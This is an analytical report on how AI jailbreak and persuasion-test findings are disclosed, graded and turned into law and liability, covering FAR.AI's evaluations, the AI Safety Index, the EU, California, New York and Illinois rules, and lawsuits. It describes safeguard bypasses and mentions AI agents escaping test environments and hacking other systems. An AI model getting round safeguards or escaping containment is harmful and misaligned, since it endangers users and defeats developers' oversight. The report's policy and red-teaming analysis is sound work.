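*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models were willing to try to change people's minds, whereas earlier research had measured whether they could. Testing for attempts avoids exposing anyone to propaganda, and it suits the worst subjects, where even a very low success rate could be disastrous. The paper's method, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, asks one model to argue for a statement while another plays the person it is talking to. A third model judges whether the first one tried to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of kidnapping and terrorism.

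FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) reports that many models complied when asked directly. Claude Opus 4, one of the more cautious, still tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most harmful subjects. Some of Gemini's answers broke Google's policies. FAR.AI told Google, which began work on the problem. By August 2025, the rate at which the latest version of Gemini 2.5 agreed to argue for extreme positions was more than 50 percentage points lower than that of the versions tested earlier.

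*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the most harmful subjects. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including requests to argue for mass murder and child sexual abuse. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. Only two small, old models in the original study had done worse than Gemini 3 Pro.

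FAR.AI describes this as a test without jailbreaks, though its standard instructions told the model it was taking part in research, which is close to the false framing many jailbreaks use. When FAR.AI removed that sentence and one other, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade in 75% of cases, so the framing explains only a small part of the result.

The reasoning setting mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro complied in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. The second figure is lower than the 35% reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so whether Gemini got worse depends partly on which setting is used for the comparison. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found it more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, so FAR.AI's result is unlikely to be a quirk of its method.

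### What caused the changes

FAR.AI says in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results, and that this led Google and OpenAI to make fixes. FAR.AI also asks for donations in the newsletter, so it had a reason to emphasise its influence.

The evidence that outside reporting helped is strongest for Google's first improvement. FAR.AI reported a specific problem, Google started work on it, and a later version of the same model did much better. But FAR.AI also found that Gemini's results had risen and fallen sharply between releases with no overall trend, so some of the improvement might have happened without the report.

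The evidence is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their models improved after the disclosure, but both companies were improving their safeguards at the time for other reasons. There was also no comparison group, because FAR.AI had told all three companies. Since all three received much the same information and Google's next major model did badly, disclosure isn't enough to produce a lasting improvement. The retest can't show that disclosure had no effect, because no one knows how Gemini 3 Pro would have done without it.

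It is also hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of a private warning, because FAR.AI had both published its paper and contacted the companies before the first improvements appeared. In another case, OpenAI invited FAR.AI to test GPT-5 before its release. FAR.AI got past all of the model's real-time safeguards and reports that OpenAI fixed the weakness before launch. That warning was entirely private, so OpenAI couldn't have been responding to headlines.

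FAR.AI could learn more by telling companies about half of the harmful subjects and withholding the rest. If the next models improved only on the disclosed subjects, the companies were probably responding to the warning, though narrowly. If the models improved equally on both halves, either the companies had made a broader repair or the disclosure had made no difference. Comparing them with a company that had been told nothing could help show which. Withholding a dangerous weakness for an experiment would be hard to justify, so FAR.AI could keep only the less harmful subjects secret.

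Outsiders can repeat the test because FAR.AI published its code. Begmuratov repeated it on a small scale in a five-week project and found that four open models produced arguments for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. This supports the original finding about conspiracy theories, but it doesn't check the findings on the closed models or the most harmful subjects.

Two points seem well established. Developers can get close to zero on this test, since two have. A fix to one model may not carry over to the next, so whoever reports a problem should retest for it after every major release.

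### Turning findings into grades

Few customers or legislators will read a dozen technical reports, so some organisations combine the evidence into a grade for each company. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. It then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who awarded letter grades in the areas they knew. To get each company's overall grade, the Institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

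Three of the areas relate most directly to safeguards. Risk Assessment covers how well a company tests its models and lets others test them. Current Harms covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, and Safety Frameworks covers the company's written rules for managing severe risks.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
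| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| SpaceXAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The Institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table gives a C. The C seems right, because OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the other companies' grades follow the same rule.

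A jailbreak has very little effect on these grades. If the experts weighted all nine indicators of Current Harms equally, each would account for one fifty-fourth of the overall score, and a company that went from an F to an A on one of them would gain only about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. The experts can choose their own weights, so the real effect could be larger, but readers can't tell because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The Current Harms grade also isn't a guide to how easily someone can jailbreak a product. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same grade, even though FAR.AI found large differences between their safeguards a few weeks later. The same grade may be fair for the area as a whole, which also includes lawsuits over suicides, privacy and military work.

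The 3 June deadline also means that the grades take no account of the Fable 5 withdrawal, FAR.AI's leaderboard or the GAO test.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the Institute and its own experts. The Institute admits it can't verify what companies say and often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. One expert called the Current Harms area "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Another objection is that a few indicators measure agreement with the Institute more than safety. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company with excellent safeguards could miss the credit for endorsement because it thinks the ban is a mistake.

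The Index is more useful for finding gaps that the companies share. It reports that none of the nine had run a controlled trial of human uplift on the main model the Index assessed. So when one of them says that a jailbreak would not have helped an attacker much, it probably lacks the best kind of evidence for that claim.

There is little sign that the grades have made companies safer. Of the eight companies the Institute had also graded in Winter 2025, only Meta improved, while three stayed the same and four fell. The Institute had added two indicators, on incidents and military use, and one expert, so these changes in method may explain some of the change in grades. SpaceXAI's grade fell from a D to an F, and for the first time it did not answer the survey. Bad grades may sometimes lead a company to stop cooperating, though one missing survey isn't enough to show that this happened here.

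### Who gets tested and where attackers go

Critics of this scrutiny say it punishes the wrong companies. A developer that gives outside experts early access and lets them publish will have more of its weaknesses made public than one that ignores outside reports, while attackers go to whichever model is easiest to break. The Fable 5 case fits this complaint because the government acted against one of the best-defended models on the market. Davies reports that models with open weights are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

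Testers can avoid much of this unfairness. FAR.AI didn't need special access to run its leaderboard test, and its worst results were for the two companies with the weakest safeguards. Testing an open model doesn't require permission either. When a test does depend on a company's cooperation, the tester can report how much help it had and how long the jailbreak took. Readers can then see that a jailbreak that took experts hours with the developer's help is a better result for the company than one that took minutes without it. The AI Safety Index also gives companies credit for allowing outside testing, and OpenAI's strong external testing is one reason it ranked first in Risk Assessment.

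The problem of attackers going elsewhere is harder to solve. FAR.AI acknowledges it and argues that everyone's security depends on the weakest frontier model that attackers can reach. This is a good argument for a minimum standard for every developer, but it also means that further pressure on the strongest companies will sometimes achieve very little. If an open model can already explain how to build a certain bomb, making Claude refuse more firmly protects hardly anyone. But only the most capable models can do some tasks, such as finding software flaws that every other tool has missed. An attacker refused by one of those models has no equally good alternative, so holding its developer to a higher standard can prevent real harm.

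## Laws and official powers that make jailbreak findings count

A bad grade or a critical news story can embarrass a developer, but governments can also demand documents, impose fines and take a product off the market. Most laws on frontier models, however, contain little or nothing about jailbreaks. They tend to require a company to publish its own safety rules and follow them, so whether a jailbreak puts the company in breach of the law depends largely on what the company promised.

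| Instrument | In force | What it requires of safeguards | Who can ask for evidence | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Adversarial testing and, under the Code, safeguards that withstand jailbreaks | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, which the company must follow | No office has a specific power to order tests; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
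| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | The Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | The auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Nothing | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | None |

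### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these developers to carry out and document adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

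The Act doesn't specify how well a model has to do in these tests. But companies that sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

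"Sufficiently" is open to argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the part of the Code that narrows it. Companies must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may release the model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The company still makes this judgement, but it must commit to measurable limits that the Commission can check.

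If an outside group publishes a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, the Act's independent scientific panel can alert the Commission. The Commission can then ask the developer for its test records, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the safeguards are inadequate, it can require better ones or restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a company for withholding information or giving misleading answers. This power could matter as much as the others, because outsiders usually can't find out what a developer knew about a jailbreak or when.

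Companies that sign the Code also agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. Among other things, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms restrict testers far less than the confidentiality agreements in the weapons bounties, though it isn't clear that a bounty participant would count as an independent evaluator.

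### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outsiders to check that those safeguards work.

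A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision; or escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes some of the best-known jailbreak findings. GAO obtained plans for ordinary bombs and for attacks on the electrical grid with drones and guns, none of which are on the list. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to help people look for software flaws, but the law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out largely by itself. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons come much closer to meeting the definition, although FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct,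 let alone expert-level.

California law would not usually require a developer to report a jailbreak, even one that created a catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", but the incident must involve either actual harm or a model deceiving its own developer. A company that learns of a universal jailbreak for nerve agents therefore does not have to report it until someone is hurt.

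Jailbreak findings can still matter under SB 53, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company promises in its framework to test every model against all published universal jailbreaks, and an outsider then breaks its newest model with one that is a year old, the attorney general could reasonably ask whether the company ran the test. If the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, a violation would be much harder to prove, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

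The fines are small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company covered by the main duties. By contrast, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million under the EU's rules.

SB 53 is stricter about the common excuse that the information was already public. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is public in a similar form only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models). The developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot.

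SB 53 also bars companies from silencing or punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This might protect an employee who reports that the company has ignored a serious jailbreak. It would not protect an outside tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because it covers only employees.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, which has no such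 ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, signed on 27 March 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Unlike California, New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The office might be able to specify what a proper test of safeguards includes without new legislation.

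Illinois passed its law on 6 July 2026 and was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

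However, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its chatbot is safe. An auditor may accept records showing that the company ran the tests it promised, and not try any jailbreaks itself. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The audits should still make it riskier for companies to announce a test and not run it, because the auditor can ask for the results.

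### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

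The order addresses what a model can do but doesn't mention how easily someone could bypass its safeguards. The tests could still help officials judge a jailbreak, because officials would already know what abilities the safeguards were holding back. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, but not for jailbreaks. Its only enforcement provision directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty.

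The executive order of 2 June states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign nationals to use Fable 5. The department relied on export law rather than the order, so there was no formal contradiction, but a developer who had read the order would have had little reason to expect the requirement.

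### Official action that does and doesn't rest on jailbreaks

The Fable 5 directive is the clearest case of a government acting against a developer because of a jailbreak. Three later cases drew similar headlines but have much less to do with jailbreaks.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Jailbreaks could easily come up, since they are evidence of how well safeguards work, but there is no public evidence that a jailbreak prompted the investigation.

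Even so, the FTC could be more useful than the state laws to people who report jailbreaks. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if they don't put 50 lives at risk. If a company advertises that its chatbot won't help anyone build a weapon but hasn't answered a report of a universal jailbreak, the advertisement may be deceptive. For a first offence, though, the FTC can usually get only an order about future conduct, with fines if the company breaks it.

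The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These were failures to contain models during testing, not jailbreaks by users of a product. But the investigations could show how the Commission uses its new powers to demand evidence, and it could use the same powers after a jailbreak.

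In the third case, a civil lawsuit, Public Citizen and other non-profits ask a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The non-profits sued on 12 November, six days before GAO's test became public. They could use the test as further evidence, but a jailbreak is stronger evidence of weak safeguards in one product than of a need to halt development across the industry.

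### Can a known jailbreak prove negligence?

Victims can't sue under the Illinois law, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. But neither law takes away claims under other laws, so someone injured with a chatbot's help could still sue its developer for negligence or for selling a defective product.

To prove negligence, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. If the company knew about a jailbreak and didn't fix it, that is good evidence that it failed to take reasonable care, because it had been warned of a specific danger. The evidence is much stronger if the company had six months to respond than if it had two days. The company could defend a long delay by showing that it was busy with a more dangerous jailbreak or that an early fix had failed.

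Causation is harder to prove. The victim would have to show that the attacker used the reported jailbreak, or one that the fix would also have stopped, and that the chatbot's answers made a difference to the attack. If the attacker used an unrelated method, the ignored report suggests that the company was careless but not that its carelessness led to the attack.

A lawsuit can at least uncover evidence. In American courts, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, which might include conversation logs, testers' reports and emails about whether to fix a jailbreak. A confidentiality agreement between the company and a tester doesn't normally prevent this. The public may therefore learn more about how a developer handles jailbreaks from one lawsuit than from years of voluntary reports.

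### The defence that the user evaded the safeguards

OpenAI has used this defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company that August. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of the product. It pointed out that its terms forbid users from bypassing safety measures, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

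The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he had got around ChatGPT's refusals by giving a false reason for his questions, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea. If so, this was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but it took almost no skill. It is also hard to blame only the user for getting past a safeguard when the product suggested how to do it.

In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product defect claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that publishes the results of its own jailbreak tests would struggle to argue it didn't foresee jailbreaks. It might more plausibly argue that it couldn't have foreseen a new attack that took experts weeks to develop. A jury could also decide that the user was partly to blame and reduce the damages.

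OpenAI's response is one party's argument, not a court ruling. Even a ruling in its favour might not help a developer much after a terrorist attack. Adam Raine had used ChatGPT under OpenAI's terms, but someone hurt by a bomb has usually not agreed to the developer's terms or misused its chatbot. The developer would then have to rely on the weaker argument that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

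### Does liability discourage companies from keeping records?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason developers leave jailbreak reports unanswered. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony supporting SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI later backed away from the bill after public criticism.

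OpenAI's support for the bill shows that it cared about liability, but doesn't show that it or anyone else had ignored a report because of liability concerns. Ignorance is also a poor defence against a negligence claim, because courts consider what a reasonable company would have known as well as what the company actually knew. A company that offers no way to report jailbreaks might look more careless than one that received a report and was slow to act.

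To meet the requirements that SB 3444 sets in return, a developer with a safety protocol could agree to follow the EU's safety rules or make a suitable agreement with a US federal agency, according to the bill's text on the Illinois General Assembly's website. Companies might be more willing to keep honest records if those records could no longer lead to large damages in court, but they would also have less reason to fix the jailbreaks they recorded.

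It would be better for the law to require developers to log every credible report of a serious jailbreak, with the date and what they did about it, so that a missing log would itself be a violation. Illinois already has a similar rule for audits, which requires developers to keep the full report for as long as they offer a frontier model and for five years afterwards. American evidence rules are also a useful precedent, because a victim generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent before it. Companies therefore needn't fear that fixing a problem will count as an admission of fault. That protection doesn't cover a report the company received before anyone was hurt.

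### Companies' own rules on release

Before any law required it, several companies had written rules about when to release a model. METR compares 12 of these safety frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Under most of them, the company tests what the model can do, and if the model reaches a dangerous level of ability, the company must have strong enough safeguards in place before release. All 12 include safeguards for released models. Nine also commit the company to halting a release that isn't ready, but those of Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA do not.

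Jailbreak findings are evidence about whether a model's safeguards are strong enough, but the company decides how much the findings matter. OpenAI says in its framework that it doesn't release a model with "High" capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". It released GPT-5.6 after the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing and OpenAI had mitigated the ones reported to it. This may have been a sensible decision, but it shows that OpenAI can consider risks "sufficiently minimized" before testers stop finding universal jailbreaks.

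The companies' frameworks also use different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Under either baseline, a company can't excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's badly protected chatbot. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a company using that test could decide that its own safeguards matter less once a rival releases something equally dangerous.

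SB 53 has made these promises more important, because California can now fine a large developer that breaks them. But the state can enforce only what a company has promised. xAI's framework didn't commit the company to much, because it described the thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

Anthropic is a recent example of a company linking release to safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic can apparently still offer new models to vetted customers, as it did with Mythos 5. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve security and alignment.

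Anthropic announced the pause less than two weeks after its stock market listing, when holding back products could have upset its new shareholders, which makes the pause more credible as a sacrifice. But Anthropic decides when its filters have improved enough, and it could end the pause early if competitors started taking its customers. It could make the promise easier to check by publishing a target in advance, such as a minimum time for outside experts to find a universal jailbreak and a maximum rate of false refusals. If it added the promise to its safety framework, breaking that promise could also violate SB 53.

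### Senator Hassan's proposals

Maggie Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress and plans to make AI safety the subject of one of her first hearings, according to Mascaro. She requested the GAO test, but the remedies are her own, since GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) lists concluding observations in its contents and no recommendations. Raw Story reports three proposals:

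- a ban on releasing any model that lacks adequate safeguards;
- a duty on companies to tell the police about illegal activity;
- a continuing process for updating safeguards.

This goes much further than an earlier Hassan bill, which, according to Capitol Releases, would have spent $10 million over five years on research competitions, including work on making AI harder to manipulate.

The reporting requirement responds to a gap, since OpenAI banned people who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons but did not notify the authorities. But even an accurate classifier flags far more honest users than criminals. If companies had to report every flag, the police would waste most of their time and many innocent people would come under suspicion. Companies should have to report a conversation only after a person has reviewed it and found good reason to believe that someone is planning a crime.

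The best argument for blocking releases is that a company that waits for better safeguards loses customers to one that doesn't. Hassan says that companies face "extraordinary competitive pressures to get their models out the door". A rule that applies to every company removes much of the disadvantage of waiting. Fines are also a weak deterrent when the maximum is $1 million, and they can't undo an attack.

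A law could also be fairer than the present arrangement. The government acted against Fable 5 without published criteria, whereas a statute could set out for every developer what the test is, how long officials have to decide and how to appeal.

The main difficulty is defining "adequate". Requiring that nobody can find a jailbreak would ban every frontier chatbot, while leaving the definition to officials would let a government use the law against companies it dislikes. A measurable standard is possible, but the existing tests aren't ready to be used in law. FAR.AI's standard would have blocked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but it leaves out adaptive attacks and false refusals.

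In their replies to GAO, the companies complained that it had no control group. SpaceXAI added that paid American accounts, like the one GAO used for Grok, have a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. In writing a law, Congress would therefore also need to decide whether a safeguard is inadequate whenever someone can bypass it or only when the answers provide real uplift, and which version of a product has to meet the standard.

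An American ban also couldn't recall open models released abroad. That limit matters least for the most capable models, so a narrow law covering only those models and a few dangers, such as biological weapons and serious hacking, would be easier to defend than a general one.

Any test before release can also miss a jailbreak that someone finds a week later. Hassan's third proposal, the continuing process, could therefore be more useful than the power to block a release, particularly if it gave developers a deadline for repairing serious jailbreaks and let outsiders check the repairs. Congress could pass that part without first agreeing on how safe a model must be before release.
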